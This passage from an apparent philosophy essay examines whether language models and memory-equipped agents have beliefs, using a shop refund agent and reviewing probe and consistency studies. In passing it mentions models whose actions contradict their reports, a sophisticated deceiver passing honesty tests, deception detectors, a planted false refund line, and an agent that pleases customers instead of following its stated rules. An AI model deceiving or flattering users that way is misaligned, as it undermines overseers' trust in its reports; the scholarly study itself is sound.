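Second, as the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. Six others were compatible with the rule but did not clearly follow it, and one broke it.

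A model that acts on more than it reports is an unusual case for both theories, and it differs from Daniel, whose conduct is worse than his words. Representationalists can say that the model's belief is the representation guiding its actions, which is more accurate than the one it puts into words. But Yamin and colleagues looked only at outputs, so their results can't show that such a representation exists. Dispositionalists can accept the results as they stand and say that the stronger models come close enough to believing what they report. How close is close enough may depend on whether a doctor relies on the models' reports or on their decisions. Yamin and colleagues warn that passing both tests wouldn't prove that a report was honest, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

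Other results are mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often give useful estimates of their own uncertainty, but mostly answer despite that uncertainty, even when a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models that had to decide whether to take on contracts chose approximately rationally given their own estimates of success. Stronger models may account for part of the difference between studies. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that the most capable models tested were largely consistent across 16 kinds of question and decision, while weaker ones were much less so. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the bets are better evidence that a model's actions can contradict its words than that this happens in the strongest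 models of 2026.

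## Beliefs that no stored sentence records

The shop's manager notices that for a month the agent has asked for a photograph before agreeing to any refund for damage. She searches the memory store for "photo", "picture" and "image" and finds nothing. If the agent believes that damage claims need a photograph, that belief is not a sentence in its memory store.

Daniel Dennett described a similar case in his 1977 review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency arose from many computations about particular moves and positions.

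A dispositionalist can count the program's habit as part of a believer's pattern, but only a small part, since the program can't answer questions about queens or advise another player. The shop's agent can do more, so the manager has more ways to test it. She could ask it whether customers have to send a photograph, have it write a guide for a new employee who will handle refunds, and give it a case in which an employee has already inspected the broken lamp. If the agent answers yes, puts photographs in the guide, and doesn't ask for one when an employee has seen the damage, it seems to believe that the shop needs evidence and that a photograph provides it. If it denies the requirement but keeps asking for photographs, it has a habit that its other conduct doesn't support.

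In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two options that differ in several graded attributes, then compare the attribute each model reports as most important with the pattern in its choices.

### Why some rules must stay unwritten

Fodor replied to Dennett in 1987 that a thought needs an explicit representation if having that thought is a step in the process that leads to an action. He assumed that the chess program never has the thought that its queen should come out early, so it needs no representation of that thought. It does need representations of the board, because it computes with them. On Fodor's view, a mind must represent the contents of its thoughts, but the rules by which it handles them can be built in.

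Many agents write out some reasoning before they act. If "I should get a photograph first" appears in that text each time, the thought is a step in the process, even though the agent never saves it to the file. If the agent asks the customer for a photograph without writing this first, we can't tell from its written reasoning whether such a step occurred, and would have to look in the activations.

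Fodor could hardly have required a representation for every rule, because that requirement leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles writes down a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still refuses the conclusion, so Achilles has to write down another premise, and so on forever.

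Suppose the shop's agent has the refund line in its context, but the model doesn't pay when the customer asks for the money. The shop could add the sentence "If we have agreed to a refund and the customer asks for it, pay the amount", but the model would have to apply that sentence to order 4471. If it didn't, the shop could add "When the conditions of a rule hold, follow the rule", but the model would have to apply that too. At some point the model must respond to sentences in the right way without consulting another sentence, and only its weights enable it to do this. The program around the model also follows rules that no stored sentence expresses. In Smallville, the program was coded to rank entries by recency, but no character had a memory about recency.

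Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in 1949 against the idea that people act intelligently only by first considering a rule. People can consider a rule well or badly, so if that idea were right, they would first have to consider a rule for considering rules.

This argument shows that an agent must have some know-how outside its file, but not which know-how. The shop could easily write down the rule about photographs, for example. The argument also doesn't show that know-how is belief. If someone asks the agent what "Refund agreed" means and it replies that the shop owes the customer that amount, its skill in using the phrase comes with an ordinary belief about what the phrase means. But its tendency to move from "the lamp is cracked and the customer is angry" to "the lamp is cracked" is part of what makes the agent able to have beliefs, and isn't plausibly a belief itself.

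### Tacit beliefs

The content of a belief can also go unwritten. The agent that has stored "Refund agreed for order 4471: $40" will readily say that the refund is less than $50, less than $51 and less than a million dollars. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* gives a similar example with Cynthia, who knows that there are a few beers in her fridge and would agree that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. If she believes all of this, she has infinitely many beliefs, and nobody thinks she has stored each one separately.

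Several representationalists writing between the late 1970s and the early 1990s answered this problem by distinguishing *core* beliefs, which a person has explicitly stored, from *tacit* beliefs, which the person can quickly derive from core ones. If Cynthia has stored the sentence that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, she can derive that there are fewer than five. Because she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer, she can also derive that there is beer in the fridge. Likewise, the refund line would be a core belief of the agent's, and its belief that the refund is under $50 would be tacit.

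One of Schwitzgebel's objections to this view is that it attributes too many beliefs to us. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can swiftly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people are only disposed to believe this about 112 until they do the sum. The same distinction applies to the agent. Before the manager asked for the total of the three refunds, the agent was surely disposed to believe that it was $80, but it would be odd to say that it already believed this. That the refund is less than $50 seems closer to something it believed all along. It is hard to draw the line between the two kinds of case, and ease of derivation doesn't seem to determine where it falls.

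Contradictions raise another objection. In standard logic, any claim follows from a contradiction by a short proof. An agent whose log lists the same refund as both "$40" and "$60" would then tacitly believe every claim, including those unrelated to the refund. A representationalist can reply that only the conclusions the agent would actually draw count as tacit beliefs. This is sensible, but it makes most of the agent's beliefs depend on its dispositions.

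Schwitzgebel also objects that nothing in cognitive science supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and that we could hardly test for one. Cynthia may have stored the belief about beer and derived the one about Lucky Lager, or the reverse. We might start by comparing how quickly she answers questions about each, but the time she takes to process the words would confound the results.

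The last objection is much weaker for a language agent with a readable file. The manager can see that the file contains "$40" and doesn't contain "less than $50". She can also change the line to "$60", and if the agent then denies that the refund is less than $50, it was deriving its answer from the line.

### Facts in the weights

The core/tacit distinction doesn't account for the shop agent's belief that Paris is the capital of France. The agent will state this fact, use it when it estimates a delivery time, and correct a customer who gets it wrong, but its file has no line about France from which to derive the belief. The distinction doesn't account for the agent's habit of asking for photographs either, unless the agent derives it from some stored sentence about fraud.

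Representationalists can best account for the agent's apparent beliefs about Paris by saying that its weights also store representations. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest this when they apply the distinction between standing and occurrent beliefs to language models. The standing representations would be in the weights, and the occurrent ones would be the activations that arise when the model processes a prompt. Representationalists could instead deny that the agent believes anything about Paris, but it meets the tests for such beliefs better than it meets those for many of the facts in its file. It would also be strange for an agent to believe its notes about order 4471 but nothing about France.

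Some evidence suggests that the weights store facts separately enough for the distinction between core and tacit to apply. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work from 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model seemed to work out the answer rather than recall it directly. Activations representing Texas appeared first and helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with activations for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and a representationalist could call those core and the answer tacit.

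This took specialist work for a single question, and nobody can list the core beliefs in a model's weights the way one can list the lines in a file. The Dallas case suggests that the division exists for some facts. For others, including the need for photographs, the weights may contain no stored sentence or even a stored fact. The habit might come from thousands of slight tendencies that the model picked up from text about shops.

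Grace Helton's account of belief gives a different reason to doubt that facts in the weights are beliefs. She argues that people ought to revise any belief when they get strong evidence against it, and that they ought to do so only if they can. A model's weights don't change after training, so whatever is in them can't respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still respond to evidence within a conversation. It might therefore have occurrent beliefs, while the fixed representations in its weights guide its actions and inferences without being beliefs.

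A memory store gives the agent a way to override such a habit. If the manager tells the agent that photographs are no longer necessary, it can write "Do not ask for photographs of damaged items" in its file, and the next time it may act on that line instead of its habit. If it does, the agent as a whole has changed its mind about something it held only in its weights, much as a person might use a note to themselves to overcome a stubborn habit.

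### One number behind sixteen answers

A dispositionalist who says that an agent has an unwritten belief needs a way to find out what the belief is, and that method cannot rely on a pattern that an observer could read into any behavior. Smolin and Wilder addressed this problem in an experiment. They looked for the degree of belief that best explained a model's answers, then checked whether it predicted answers they had not used to find it.

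They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three domains:

- profiles of patients, some of whom had chronic kidney disease;
- transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf;
- descriptions of social science experiments, in which the model had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each case involved a yes-or-no question that the model couldn't answer with certainty, such as whether a patient had a disease. Smolin and Wilder asked for sixteen outputs per case. Three reported how likely the answer was to be yes, as a number, a range and a point on a five-step scale. The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. The model made one of these without further guidance. For the other twelve, it was given one of four cut-offs, each expressed in three ways.

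For example, the prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%. It might instead offer a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. If p is the chance of illness, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 20%. Or it might specify that missing an ill patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one, which also makes 20% the cut-off. Someone who wanted only the best average result would give the same answer to all three.

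Smolin and Wilder assume that one number, z, lies behind all sixteen outputs for a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and it represents the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The reported probability scatters around z. Each decision depends on z through a formula that one can write as:

logit P(yes) = β × (logit(z) − logit(τ)), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here τ is the cut-off at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β is how sharply its choices change around that point. In an invented example with a cut-off of 0.20, a patient for whom z is 0.10 and another for whom z is 0.30 would have these chances of being screened:

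| | z = 0.10 | z = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices follow the belief closely (β = 4) | 4% | 90% |
| Choices follow the belief loosely (β = 0.5) | 40% | 57% |

The formula has to be this simple because, with a complicated enough decoding rule, a single number with enough decimal places could encode any behaviour, and we could learn nothing about belief from the result. Smolin and Wilder therefore require that a higher z always make the model more inclined towards the choice that suits a yes.

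The researchers estimated the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each new case, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. One measure of success was how often the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. For the best models, the model's stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of z inferred from all its other responses.

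The weaker models were much harder to predict. Their choices moved in the right direction as z rose, but only loosely, as in the second row of the table. They also treated equivalent prompts differently, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow a stated cut-off. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have something like degrees of belief, though not ones that they hold as probabilities and apply consistently. Smolin and Wilder also estimated the formulas on two domains and applied them to the third, and did the same with three ways of expressing a cut-off. Predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got considerably worse for the weaker ones.

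*Capable* here means scoring high on a general index of performance, which is different from being large. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tested consistency with multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so that no answer could be wrong. Size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so a model may be more consistent in what it accepts without being better at reasoning from it.

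### Copies that reason differently

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the belief belongs to the model or to one run of it. They had each model reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

About half of the variation among a model's answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning it had started from. If one run had reasoned towards suspecting that Jamie was the werewolf, answers continuing from that text tended to be higher than answers continuing from another. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually still helped to predict those that followed another, though less well. This part tested only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so it doesn't show how much the strongest models vary.

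Reasoning that a model writes into its context works rather like a line retrieved from a file, because it shapes what the model concludes afterwards. If the shop ran two copies of its agent and each saved its own reasoning about a customer's honesty, the copies might come to treat that customer differently even though they had the same weights. Part of what each copy believed about the customer would then be in its text, and the background that made their beliefs similar would be in the weights.

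But none of the models in this experiment had a memory store. Every prompt contained the whole patient profile or game transcript, and the model made each decision separately. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work go beyond single decisions. Their results therefore don't show whether a model's degree of belief survives for days, whether new evidence changes it appropriately, or whether it stays coherent when the evidence is in a file that retrieval may miss. The model also formed its belief about each patient on the spot, as people do about 112, so the results reflect how coherently a model responds to a new case more than what it believed beforehand.

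The shop could adapt the method by asking sixteen questions about order 4471 over two weeks, some worded like the refund line and some not. If the agent answers "$40" to the first group and "I can find no refund" to the second, no single z will fit both. Two values of z, one for each retrieval result, might fit well, and in these terms the agent would then have a fragmented mind. The agent's rule about photographs would need a different test, since it is a general practice rather than a guess about one case.

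### Stored text, text in context, or activations

Representationalists will want to know which representation in the agent corresponds to z. Smolin and Wilder inferred this number from outputs, and it appears in the model's text only if the model states it. They don't claim that an inner state must match it, but they think researchers could use their method to learn what to look for.

A language agent's beliefs might be found in its stored text, the text in its context or its activations. A line can be in both the stored text and the context and still not work as a belief, as with the refund that Claude Opus 4.8 quoted but wouldn't pay. If the model does treat the line as true, that should show in its activations, but these are hard to interpret and last only as long as the conversation.

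The stored line and the activations it produces can belong to one belief, with the line as the standing belief and the activations as the occurrent one. But this works only if the model takes the line to be true, so doubtful cases still depend on the activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose conditions for finding a state of taking a sentence to be true. They look for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to determine its output. The model's activations might tag the planted line about a $400 refund as doubtful even while the line is in its context.

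To find such tags, researchers use a *probe*, a small program separate from the model. It receives some of the model's activations without the text that produced them, and learns from examples to predict something, such as whether the text was true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. They require four things of a candidate, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

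- **Accuracy.** What the probe reads off should mostly be true, at least on matters where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should be near enough to logically consistent. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activations should work for cities, numbers and people.
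- **Use.** The representation should guide what the model outputs.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties go along with truth in sets of well-settled facts. The probe might be detecting that most people would accept a sentence, or that it is easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". Coherence alone isn't enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" behaves about as consistently as "this is true".

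Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four conditions to language models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Their probes read the model's main stream of activations and its individual attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another.

| Condition | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
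| Uniformity | A probe trained on varied material found a direction for truth that was consistent across domains |
| Use | Pushing the activations along that direction reliably changed what the model did |

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that these fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it does roughly what beliefs do. The moderate result for coherence is the weakest part of this case because Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier examples had failed on that condition. The result for use is the most important for representationalists because it shows that the direction has effects when researchers intervene on it, though the intervention may be larger than any change that occurs in normal operation.

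Goldstein and Levinstein use research on Othello to explain why it matters to test the effect of changing a model's activations. Researchers trained a small model on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Probes trained on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have preserved only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from it. So the researchers edited the activations for a square and found that the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. The model was using a representation of the board that appeared nowhere in its input.

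*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports something similar in general-purpose models. The models read symbols generated by a process with hidden states, and a probe could recover from their activations how likely each state was. No sentence in the context gave these estimates, so they are candidates for unwritten beliefs. But in this case the evidence doesn't establish that the estimates were responsible for the models' good predictions.

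Whether a belief shows up in the activations can also depend on how one reads them. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was right 32% of the time, while a probe that could attend to different parts of the text was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random answers did no better than chance, which suggests that the better probe was reading the answer from the activations and not working it out. A researcher with only the linear probe would have concluded that the activations contained almost no information about the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that told true from false statements with 94% accuracy from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, while later layers separated them less well.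 A model may therefore represent a statement as false and still output it.

If such probes were reliable, the shop could settle some of the cases that the file leaves open, such as whether an agent that repeats a user's mistake about the Great Wall has accepted it or is only going along with it. Relying on the probes now would be risky. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that to check such a detector, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes. They found that some prompts meant to make a model lie seemed to change what it believed instead, and they think the question of what a current model believes may sometimes have no definite answer. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match a model's internal states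 with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour.

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside language models because they thought the models' behaviour was too limited. The models made no long-term plans, and a bet means little to a system that can't be paid. Language agents have since made the first reason much weaker, because an agent that issues refunds gives us a good deal of behaviour to study. As for the second, Smolin and Wilder got useful results even from imaginary bets. But Herrmann and Levinstein could start every test with the model in the same state, whereas an agent with a memory store may be in a different state after each question unless the shop restores the file.

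### Whether the whole adds up to a mind

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether systems like ChatGPT have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act, since nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two. They conclude that these systems do have internal representations. They argue that the activations carry information about the world and cause outputs, that the model reasons with them in familiar ways, that their structure resembles that of the things they represent, and that training selected them for something like a purpose.

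Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second question open. The behavior of agents that write and debug software over many steps is strong evidence of beliefs and goals, but they give three reasons for caution. The agent's goals come from its user, its dispositions seem to be a shallow patchwork from different stages of training, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent builds up no lasting set of beliefs. The last reason doesn't apply to an agent with a memory store like the shop's, which keeps its record of order 4471 from one conversation to the next.

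The threat they take most seriously is instability, the tendency of a model to behave quite differently when someone slightly rewords a prompt. One reply they suggest is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. That would suit a chatbot that writes poems one day and plays chess the next, but not the shop's agent, since an agent that exists for one session can't have had the habit of asking for photographs all month. Their other suggestion is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varying outputs. If the shop's agent drops its request for a photograph whenever a customer sounds annoyed, the manager would have some reason to think that it has been trying to please customers and never believed that damage claims need a photograph.
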